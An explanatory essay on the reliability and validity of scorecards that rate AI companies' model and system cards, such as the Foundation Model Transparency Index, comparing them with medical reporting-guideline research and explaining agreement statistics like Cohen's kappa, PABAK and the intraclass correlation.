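# Checklist scores for AI model and system cards: how reliable and valid they are

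## What is scored, and how a document becomes a number

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what went into building it. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and the product that people use. Developers apply the two names loosely, and researchers often call either one a model report.

Since 2023, several groups have given such documents numerical scores. They list the things a developer ought to disclose, called items, look for each one in what the developer has published, and add up the marks. The list, its scoring rules and its results for several companies or models make up a scorecard, and the total for one company or model is its disclosure score. How far to trust that score depends on its reliability, which is whether another scorer would reach the same number from the same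 document, and on its validity, which is whether it measures what readers think it measures.

### Model cards, system cards and their readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card as a remedy for hidden bias in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They pointed out that commercial face recognition systems had reached users before anyone showed how much worse they worked on darker-skinned women. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page card with nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may change its performance (such as the group a person belongs to, or the camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results for each group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card was meant for seven kinds of reader, from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and the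 people its output affects.

Mitchell and colleagues did not design the card as a test. They described their sections as "not intended to be complete or exhaustive" and told developers to adapt them. They accepted that a company might keep its training techniques private, and wrote that details of the training data might be impossible to provide in practice. A scorer who takes off a point for leaving out training data details is applying a stricter standard than the original paper did.

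The documents have since become longer and less alike. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the cards of five leading models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 focused on attacks by outside testers and on biological risk, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered interpretability studies and the model's welfare. Across those five cards and 100 more from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they counted 947 different section titles. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

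The content of cards varies as much as their headings do, sometimes within one company. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The agency complained that readers cannot tell from such a gap whether the developer is hiding the information or does not know it. Organisations that sent it comments also disagreed about who the reader is. Hugging Face thought of a model's prospective users and Mozilla of regulators starting an investigation, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could follow.

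There is some evidence that people act on the cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied 32,000 of them in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that they had a moderate effect on how often users download a model. Specialists also read the cards. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess the reporting rather than the models.

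### One item, from published text to a point

A team centred on Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored large AI companies since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scored 13 companies on 100 items, each worth one point or none. The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering every item, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, the team compiled the report itself from websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent search the same kinds of source for anything the team had missed.

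Item 1 covers the methods the developer uses to acquire data for its model. The rule lists seven possible answers: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own products, licensed data, new data from human workers, model-generated data, and anything else.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a passage from the Claude 4 system card as the evidence for Anthropic. In it, Anthropic says it trained the models on public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated internally. The scorers counted these sources as crawling, licensing, human annotation, own products and synthetic data under the rule, and gave the point. Two of those matches took some interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't mention licensing or synthetic data by name in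 the passage.

Google answered the same item itself and received no points. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company wrote that it used "most of these industry methods" and described, "for example", web documents, code, images, audio, video and human preference data. The scorers objected that Google had not answered in terms of the seven methods, and that "for example" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

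Both decisions are defensible. Google's "most" leaves readers unsure which methods it omitted. But Anthropic did not say its list was complete either, so a stricter scorer could have withheld that point too. The team was that strict with Anthropic on item 13, about methods of processing data, where it refused the point because the word "including" made the list look open-ended.

Two members of the team separately scored every item for every company. They disagreed on about one mark in ten and settled these differences by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week for a first reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 items, and their scores rose by 9.71 points to a final average of 40.69. Nearly a quarter of the final average therefore came from this exchange. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, an FMTI score depends partly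 on how much effort a company puts into responding to the FMTI.

The point for item 1 goes into the "upstream" domain, whose 34 items cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model. Another 30 items cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. The team adds up the points from all three domains, counting every item equally. Anthropic earned only three upstream points, including the one for item 1, which added as much to its total as publishing a model's weights would have.

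### Five scorecards

Other groups produce scores in quite different ways. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied a checklist named STREAM to what three developers reported about testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mamirov and colleagues had language models do the scoring in their Atlas.

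| Scorecard | What it scores | Items | Marks | From marks to result | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | 13 companies, each through its flagship model | 100 | 1 or 0 | Plain sum out of 100 | Two team members per item; companies reply |
| STREAM v1 (Reed and colleagues) | Three model reports, test by test | 28 | Satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied | Grid of marks, with counts of items met; no overall total | Usually two analysts per test, then all three authors |
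| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks of 12 companies | 65 | Percentage per item | Weighted score in per cent | SaferAI researchers |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Nine companies | 37, in six domains | Letter grade per domain | Average of the reviewers' grades | Seven outside experts |
| AI Transparency Atlas (Mamirov and colleagues) | Public documentation of 50 models | 36 | Detailed, mentioned, absent | Weighted sum out of 100% | Three language models, by majority |

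These schemes score different things, so "Anthropic's score" in a press report could refer to any of them. STREAM is the only one that scores just the model report. The Atlas comes close, but its software searches the web for each item and may find the answer in a blog post or code repository. The FMTI scores a company, using information the company has published or provides in writing for the index. SaferAI scores policies, which contain promises about future conduct and may not mention any particular model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aims to grade conduct itself, so its reviewers see benchmark results, safety incidents and questionnaire answers alongside the model cards.

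STREAM has 28 items, but they don't all apply to the same test. Three apply only if people graded the test, three others only if a model did, and some others depend on whether the test has a human baseline. At most 23 apply to a test graded only by people or only by a model, and Reed and colleagues use 23 as the total when they report results. The Atlas also has two counts, but there the discrepancy looks like an error. Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections, while their table of weights lists 36, whose weights add up to 100%.

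FLI's index is hardly a checklist, because its 37 items organise the evidence but nobody adds them up. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain, decides how much weight to give each item, and awards a grade from A to F. FLI averages the grades on the American grade-point scale and converts the average back into a letter, which loses information. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, the same as Google DeepMind's 2.01, although 2.3 would have earned a C+.

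The weights in the Atlas are fixed and public. A description of how a model handles jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into ignoring its rules) counts for up to 4% of the total score, and figures on energy use count for up to 1%. Mamirov and colleagues do not state how much of an item's weight a model receives when the verdict is only "mentioned".

As of early December 2026, the latest FMTI appears to be the December 2025 edition, whose paper (Wan and colleagues) has since been published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. FLI publishes twice a year, and its latest edition appears to be the fourth, from July 2026. The FMTI and STREAM results cover models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and their developers have since released stronger ones. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a new assessment from Partnership on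 AI, whose two authors read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 developers document their models' effects in the world.

### Reliability and validity in plain words

If a second team of scorers applied the same rule to the same text and gave Google the point for item 1, the scoring would be unreliable, because the mark would depend on who awarded it. The same scorer may also decide differently a month later. Two teams may not even score the same text, because they have to find it first. When Wan and colleagues compared their own search with their AI agent's, they found that the agent had found material that people had missed on an average of 13 items per company, and had missed material that people had found on eight.

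If every scorer instead agreed on the zero, the score would be perfectly reliable. A reader could still wrongly conclude that Google doesn't disclose where its data come from, when the company named several kinds of data but didn't sort them into the required categories. This is a problem of validity, which concerns how the score is interpreted, so a score is valid only for a particular interpretation.

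A disclosure score, interpreted modestly, measures how completely a developer has disclosed the information on the checklist. Measurement specialists call the property a score is meant to capture its construct, and completeness of disclosure is a fairly narrow one. Readers tend to also want to know whether the company is candid, whether it tests its models carefully, and whether the model is safe, but each of these needs its own evidence. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may not act on what it has written.

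Reliability limits validity, since readers cannot learn much about a company from a score that changes with the scorer. But a reliable score is not necessarily valid, because an easy way to make a scorecard more reliable is to ask only trivial questions, such as whether the card has a date on it.

### What medicine has already tried

Medical researchers have been counting items in documents since the 1990s. Papers on clinical trials often left out information readers needed to judge them, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. In response, journal editors and trial specialists created reporting guidelines, which are agreed lists of what a paper should report. CONSORT, from 1996, covers randomised trials. STROBE covers observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning them a treatment, and ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. TRIPOD covers statistical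 models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Each list has about twenty to thirty items.

Other researchers then began to check published papers against these lists. A paper's adherence is the share of applicable items it reports, and calculating it is much like scoring AI companies. Mitchell and colleagues themselves likened their model card to TRIPOD. Medical researchers have also measured how often two readers agree on an item, compared papers with the study plans behind them, and run experiments in which only some authors or reviewers got a checklist. Hardly anyone has done this for AI yet.

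The medical literature on adherence covers thousands of papers by thousands of teams, whereas most AI scorecards cover about a dozen companies, and STREAM has so far covered three reports. In samples this small, one unusual score can shift the average noticeably. IBM scored 95 on the FMTI, and excluding it lowers the average from about 41 for all 13 companies to 36 for the other twelve. Adherence researchers also usually want to know how well a journal or specialty does overall, so random errors in scoring single papers largely cancel out. Readers of an AI scorecard want to know how a particular company, such as OpenAI, did, and the error in a single score is not averaged out. The medical findings can show which problems to expect in AI scorecards, but not how large those problems are.

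### Duties to publish, and what people do with the scores

Model reports were voluntary for years, but California now requires them from the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, must publish a framework that explains how they govern AI and reduce its risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) says they must also publish transparency reports about the models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Stelling and colleagues add that a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear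 what counts as a violation. According to the CalMatters digest of the bill, a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, the subject on which companies do worst in the FMTI.

A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to bring about safety and accountability. Legislators were more guarded in the act itself, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that they intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The same distinction separates a disclosure score from a safety score.

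The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic, or society-wide, risks. A developer can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set requirements, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Outside scorers can use only what a company also makes public.

The scores now reach people well beyond specialists. In July 2026 Digital Journal ran a story from the news agency AFP, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had come top of FLI's ranking. Wan and colleagues report that the first FMTI influenced a bill in the US Congress and the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mamirov and colleagues offer regulators their automatic scores, which cost less than $3 for all 50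 models, as a way to check compliance "without manual audits".

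## What measurement theory requires of a total score

A regulator who takes up that offer has to decide what to conclude from a high score. The conclusion could be modest, such as "these documents touch on most of the listed subjects", or bold, such as "this company handles dangerous technology with care". Schools and employers face much the same decision with test results, so psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to get from a score to a conclusion.

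### Four things a high score may show

Suppose a checklist asks whether the developer has described its tests of a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and a scorer gives the point. A cautious reader concludes only that the text mentions such tests. Another concludes that the text is informative enough for an outsider to tell what the testers asked, how the model did and what result would have worried them. A more trusting reader concludes that the tests were good, with the model given the tools and the number of attempts that a determined attacker would have. Someone who sees only the total may conclude that the developer acts safely and would hold back a model that did badly.

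One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Hemilä (2012), in *Quality of studies included*, repeats an example from the scales that medical researchers use to rate clinical trials. A trial earns quality points if its investigators stated how they diagnosed congestive heart failure, even if they defined it as "use of digitalis", a heart drug, which is explicit but clinically silly. The disclosure lets an expert see that the trial is weak, but it also raises the trial's score. Similarly, a developer who admits to testing an early version of its model with a handful of questions gets the point for describing its tests, while giving readers a good reason to trust the results less. Conversely, some investigators randomise their patients properly but don't report it.

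### A chain of inferences

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats the reasoning from a score to a decision as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, lists four: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. When a medical student examines an actor playing a patient, scoring turns what the examiner saw into a mark. Generalisation treats the mark as typical of how the student would do in such exams with other actors and examiners. Extrapolation treats it as an indication of how the student would do with real patients. The implications concern what to do next, such as letting the student graduate.

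A disclosure score fits this scheme if the reader extrapolates twice, first from the text to the quality of the testing behind it, and then from that quality to the developer's conduct.

| Link | What the reader concludes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The text mentions the items | Scorers working separately give the same marks, and a second search finds the same documents |
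| Scoring, with a stricter rule | The text is informative | Outsiders can answer questions about a test, or repeat it, from the text alone |
| Generalisation | The developer discloses fully, and not only on these items | Another sensible list of items puts the developers in about the same order |
| Extrapolation to testing | The evaluations were well done | Outside experts rerun them or inspect internal records, and find better work behind higher scores |
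| Extrapolation to conduct | The developer acts safely | Higher scorers have fewer serious incidents, allowing for how widely people use their models |
| Implications | The score is a good basis for a decision | People decide better with the score than without it, and developers don't start writing for the scorers |

Not every claim needs all the evidence in the table. Someone who claims only that a company's documents cover 60 of 100 items needs only the evidence in the top row. Bolder claims need more, and evidence for one link doesn't establish the next. The double scoring and second search by Wan and colleagues checked only the first link, so even perfect results would not have shown whether the companies' evaluations were any good.

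The link to conduct is the hardest to test, partly because much of what outsiders know about incidents comes from the developers. A candid company will publish more of its incidents than a secretive one, so it could look less safe.

### What counts as evidence

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. To assess either of the first two, an investigator correlates people's test scores with a criterion, which is an independent measure of the thing of interest. For a claim about the quality of a developer's testing, the criterion could be how closely an outside laboratory reproduced the developer's results.

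Even a well-run study of this kind would be imprecise because there are so few companies. If the scores of 13 developers correlated at 0.5 with the criterion, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82 by the usual approximation, a range that includes both no relation and a very strong one.

Nobody can observe intelligence or candour directly, so there is often no adequate criterion. In these cases, researchers assess construct validity by working out what else should be true if the score measured the trait, and checking as many of those predictions as possible. This work is never quite finished, so Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick also objected to dividing validity into separate types. He wanted one overall judgement that covered both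 what a score means and what happens to people when others act on it.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer science. It separates a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure meant to measure it, and lists seven aspects of validity, ranging from whether the results look plausible to the consequences of using them. Transparency, which Wan and colleagues themselves call "a nebulous concept", is a good candidate for this approach.

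The FMTI's strongest evidence is for content validity, which requires the items to cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that doesn't. Wan and colleagues reviewed the literature and consulted an advisory board and other AI researchers about their items. Discriminant validity, which a score lacks when it also measures something it wasn't meant to, is more doubtful. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Their customers may demand more documentation, so that these companies really do disclose more, or the companies may just be more willing to devote staff time to a questionnaire.

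Researchers can also compare one scorecard with another to test convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". For example, two scorecards that both reward long documents would tend to agree regardless of the documents' quality.

### Reflective and formative scores

A psychologist who adds up the answers to twenty vocabulary questions assumes that one thing, the size of a person's vocabulary, lies behind all of them. Scores of this kind are reflective, because the items are effects of an underlying trait. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write the model for item $p$ and person $i$ as

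$$y_{pi} = \alpha_p + \lambda_p \eta_i + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $\eta$ is the trait, $\lambda_p$ is how strongly the item responds to it, $\alpha_p$ is a constant that makes some items easier than others, and $\varepsilon$ is error. A person with a larger vocabulary will tend to do better on every question.

In a formative score the items together make up the thing. Bollen and Bauldry's example is exposure to stress, with items such as changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house. Stress does not make people move house, and somebody who has just moved is not especially likely to have divorced. Bollen and Bauldry split this kind further. Sometimes the items are causes of a real trait that also has other causes, so the equation for the trait needs an error term. In other cases the total is just a weighted sum that someone has found useful, which they call a composite:

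$$C_i = w_1 x_{1i} + w_2 x_{2i} + \dots + w_Q x_{Qi}$$

The $w$'s are weights that somebody chose or calculated. There is no error term because $C$ is defined as the sum, although the marks that go into it can still be wrong.

Bollen and Bauldry suggest two ways to tell the kinds apart. One is to imagine that the trait changes and ask whether all the items would change with it. The other is to imagine removing an item and ask whether the score would still measure the same thing. A twenty-question vocabulary test still measures vocabulary without one of its questions. But if researchers measure social interaction by the time people spend with friends, family, strangers and coworkers, leaving out family changes what they are measuring.

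A disclosure score is a composite by construction. If the FMTI team removed the 12 items on how companies acquire data, the remaining 88 would measure something else. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", because an authority decides which criteria make up the construct, and gives professional accreditation as an example. Accreditation is a good comparison for scorecards, because it means that an accountant has met a list of requirements, without implying that an underlying trait caused this.

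Many readers nevertheless treat the total as a sign of a trait, such as candour, and some evidence supports this. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic met all but two of the items that OpenAI met, and others besides. The two exceptions were the items on bug bounties for AI flaws and on policies for keeping and deleting data. We would expect this pattern if companies differed mainly in their general willingness to disclose, and Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to the priority that companies place on transparency. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average only 30 points, even though they let anyone download their flagship models, which is a fairly radical form of openness.

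The measurement model a total score needs therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. A composite is enough to show how much of a checklist a developer has covered, but claiming that the developer is candid requires assuming a reflective model and finding evidence for it. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) makes the same point about constructs such as socioeconomic status, which can call for different models when researchers define them differently or use them for different purposes.

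### Why Cronbach's alpha is of little help

Researchers who build a questionnaire routinely report Cronbach's alpha, named after the same Lee Cronbach, as evidence that it is reliable. Alpha measures how far the items vary together. For $k$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between pairs, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Alpha is useful for a reflective score. If all the items are effects of one trait, they should correlate, and their separate errors tend to average out as more items are added. A low alpha suggests that the items are very noisy or measure different things.

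There is no reason to expect the items in a formative score to correlate. A company's decision to publish its energy use may have nothing to do with whether it pays people to find flaws. If no two items on a checklist were correlated, alpha, which measures internal consistency, would be zero, but the total could still be an accurate count of what the developer disclosed. Kruasom says that internal consistency is not a validity criterion for formative items. Treating it as one can do harm, because the easiest way to raise alpha is to drop the items that correlate least with the rest, and those may be the only items on their subject.

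A high alpha would not prove much either. With 100 items, an average correlation of only 0.05 produces an alpha of 0.84, which most researchers would consider satisfactory, while the same correlation among ten items gives 0.34. Items can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the developer. For example, a scorer who forms a good impression of a company on the first few items may mark the others generously, which raises alpha. Alpha also does not replace a check on agreement between scorers, which requires at least two people to mark the same document.

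### Greenland and O'Rourke's case against quality scores

The most developed argument against such totals comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Some researchers gave each study a quality score and let the better studies count for more. Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) noted in *Biostatistics* that these scores had been poor predictors of what the studies found. They argued that if quality means whatever leads to more valid results, it probably has many dimensions. These dimensions may not simply add together, they differ between applications, and they are hard to judge from a published paper.

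Even if quality had only one dimension, weighting trials by it would leave the estimate biased. Suppose a drug has no effect, a sound trial finds an effect of 0, and a flawed one finds 10. Their plain average is 5. If the trials have quality scores of 8 and 4, the weighted average is (8 × 0 + 4 × 10) / 12, or about 3.3. That is closer to the true value but still wrong, because the flawed trial gets a third of the weight. Greenland and O'Rourke would accept such weights only if the weights reduced random error enough to make up for the bias.

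The argument about dimensions applies directly to AI scorecards, but the argument about weights doesn't, because scorecards don't pool study results. For example, a checklist might have five items. One is whether the developer explains how hard its testers tried to bring out everything the model can do. The other four are whether the report gives a release date, a licence, a list of languages and a contact address. An outside laboratory might then rerun the safety tests described in four reports and record how inaccurate each developer's published result was.

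| Report | Explains testers' effort | Other items met, of four | Total | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | No | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| D | No | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The item on effort perfectly separates the accurate reports from the inaccurate ones, but the total doesn't separate them at all, because the average error is 7 points both for reports that score 2 and for reports that score 3. The covariance with error is −2.5 for the item on effort and +2.5 for the sum of the other four items, so the two cancel out in the total. If C and D each supply one more of the easy items, their totals rise to 3 and 4, and a higher total then goes with a larger error.

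The numbers are invented, and the easy items do this much harm only because the developers with weaker tests meet more of them. That pattern is plausible, since providing a contact address takes little effort. A total can also hide the important item without any such pattern. When items are independent and vary equally, the correlation between each item and the total is 1 divided by the square root of the number of items, or 0.1 for a list of 100. It would be higher if the items were positively correlated.

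Greenland and O'Rourke's remedy is to analyse the effect of each quality item separately. Hemilä quotes an earlier statement by Greenland that the importance of each item then comes from the data rather than from the investigator's judgment. This works when there are hundreds of trials with measured results. With 13 companies, 100 items and no agreed outcome, nobody could estimate which items matter, so the practical lesson for AI is that readers should look at the marks for the items they care about.

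Medical researchers still disagree about quality scores, and quality scales have supported opposite conclusions about the same trials. Mao (2026) defends the scores in *Adjusting meta-analyses for study quality*, arguing that weighting by quality is unavoidable because ignoring quality amounts to treating all the studies as equally good. In Mao's simulations, weighting reduced bias whenever the reliability of the quality scale was above 0.5. This answers the objection that scores are too noisy to use, but it is a weaker defense of a scorecard whose items may have little to do with what the reader wants to know.

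### The case for having a total

Mao's argument about hidden weights applies quite well to AI. A busy official who receives 100 separate marks for each of 13 companies will form an overall impression anyway, and will probably give the most weight to whichever items came first or sounded most alarming. Other people can at least inspect and dispute the weights in a published total. A total is also easier to take in, since most people can understand that IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, but few would read the 200 marks behind those scores.

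Wan and colleagues justify measuring transparency mainly as a way to improve it. They argue that vague talk of transparency hinders improvement, while measurement "quantifies the status quo and orients progress". They add that an index becomes valuable over several editions, and that theirs is one of very few measures of AI companies tracked over time.

They also believe that the index makes companies disclose more, and the second edition provides some evidence. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on public information. Companies released new information on 16.6 items on average, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the total score, since asking companies 100 specific questions might have achieved a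 good deal without any ranking. Rank may matter somewhat, though. In 2025, the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one.

The theory of composites causes the most trouble for tracking scores over time. If the items define what a score means, then changing the items or the weights changes the composite's meaning as well as its value, as Kruasom warns. The FMTI's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had substantially revised the items and scored a different set of companies. Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company, and stopped submitting its own report that same year.

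Single items can give firmer evidence of change than a total score. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Its total score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

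## How far human scorers agree

AI21 Labs' lost point for energy use shows a real change in disclosure only if a different scorer would also have deducted it. The usual check is to have two people score the same documents independently and count how often their marks match. Medical researchers do this routinely. Of the four AI scorecards that rely on human scorers, only the FMTI publishes the result of such a check.

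### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of decisions on which the two scorers match:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{decisions with matching marks}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

This flatters the scorers whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each hand out points at random to 95% of the items will agree on about 90% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

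$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of decisions on which the first and second scorers award the point, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each awarded points at random at those rates.

Kappa can also be misleading. In 1990 the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes. The better known one is that scorers can agree very often and still have a kappa near zero. Suppose two people check 100 papers for two items, one that about half of the papers report and one that nearly all report.

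| Item | Both award the point | Only one does | Neither does | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by about half | 45 | 10 (5 each) | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Reported by nearly all | 90 | 10 (5 each) | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The scorers disagree about ten papers on each item, but kappa is excellent for the first and slightly worse than chance for the second. The second figure contains some information and shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact, because these scorers never agreed that a paper had left the item out, so they haven't shown that they can recognise an omission.

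A common response is to also report the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no item:

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

Both rows of the table have a PABAK of 0.80. PABAK is percent agreement on another scale, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement. It is most useful for a team to publish percent agreement and kappa together, with the share of points that each scorer awarded.

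Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox matters more for total scores. Suppose two scorers agree on 80 of 100 items, with both awarding the point on 40 and neither awarding it on the other 40. If each scorer awards the point on ten of the 20 disputed items, their totals are equal and kappa is 0.60. If the first scorer awards it on all 20, that scorer's total is 20 points higher, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.62. A good kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that two scorers' totals are similar.

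For totals, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the companies or papers. It has several versions. The one that counts a scorer's strictness as error is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{company}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{company}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scorer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the three variances come from differences between companies, differences in strictness between scorers, and everything else.

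### Medical papers scored twice

In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations*, Prady, Richmond and colleagues (2008) scored 90 papers on acupuncture trials. They used eight yes-or-no items from CONSORT and a longer list from STRICTA, a guideline on acupuncture details such as where the needles went and how deep. Two experienced researchers practised together on five other papers, then separately scored 19 of the 90. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for CONSORT and 0.78 for STRICTA, which most researchers would consider very good.

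Agreement varied a lot between items. Kappa was at least 0.8 on 17 of the 31 STRICTA items but below 0.4 on six others: the style of acupuncture, the response to the needle, the number of sessions, the type of needle in the control group, the frequency of the control group's sessions, and the description of control treatments other than acupuncture.

The kappa paradox probably doesn't explain these failures. In the full sample, between 43% and 73% of the relevant papers reported each of the six items, so neither answer was rare. The practitioner's training and experience, which hardly any papers reported, are not among the six. The individual kappas are rough, because they come from only 19 papers and some of the items on control treatments applied to only some of those. But Prady and colleagues concluded that part of STRICTA is ambiguous, because even after a lot of discussion they couldn't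 agree on what a few items meant.

The number of sessions is a slightly surprising item on the list, since it looks like a plain fact. Perhaps some papers gave a range, or the number planned rather than the number delivered, and the scorers differed on whether that was enough. Scorers can disagree even about a concrete item if the rule doesn't specify how much a paper has to report.

Scorers can settle many such questions by writing down their decisions. *Reporting quality of surgical randomised controlled trials in head and neck cancer* (Canagarajah, Porter and colleagues, 2021) applied CONSORT to 41 papers. The two scorers agreed on 65.8% of decisions for the first three papers. They then discussed their differences, wrote a scoring guide and scored one more paper, agreeing on 73.0% of decisions. After revising the guide, they agreed on 92.0% across ten papers.

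Canagarajah and colleagues did not report kappa, but the average paper met about two thirds of the items, so chance agreement would have been around 56%. On that assumption, kappa rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8. The rise to 0.4 is weak evidence of improvement, since a single paper gives only 37 decisions, but the rise to 0.8 is too large to attribute to chance. The checklist and the two scorers stayed the same throughout, so the reliability they reached applies to that pair using their guide. A new team starting from CONSORT alone might well begin at 66% agreement again.

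In a more recent study, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) assessed 74 reports of medical trials against the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds for trials of AI systems. Before scoring began, they wrote a guide that turned every statement in the guideline about what authors "should specify" or "should describe" into a closed question. For example, the item on the algorithm's version became a series of questions, including whether the report names the version and whether the version changed during the trial. Two reviewers then rated each item as reported, partially reported, not reported or not applicable.

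Ko and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.81. They also calculated PABAK, which was 0.84, because they were worried about the kappa paradox, and with good reason, since nearly all the reports got the same answer on some items. All but one of the 74 reports stated the intended use of the AI in the title or abstract, and none fully reported how the investigators handled poor-quality input data. The two statistics are close, so the overall result does not depend much on the correction. However, Ko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their questions, and two reviewers can consistently apply a question that does not measure what the item was meant to check.

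### When an item calls for judgement

In all three studies, the scorers mostly had to decide whether a paper contained a piece of information. Scorers agree much less when they have to judge whether something was good enough. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether a trial's result is likely to be biased. It resembles a checklist, with 22 questions in five areas, such as how the investigators randomised patients and handled missing data.

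In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people independently apply the tool to the main outcome of a random sample of trials. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a later comparison of Cochrane authors with ChatGPT, describes the four scorers' agreement as slight on the overall verdict and slight to moderate on the separate areas. *The composite quality score* reports the tool's overall agreement as 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two scorers.

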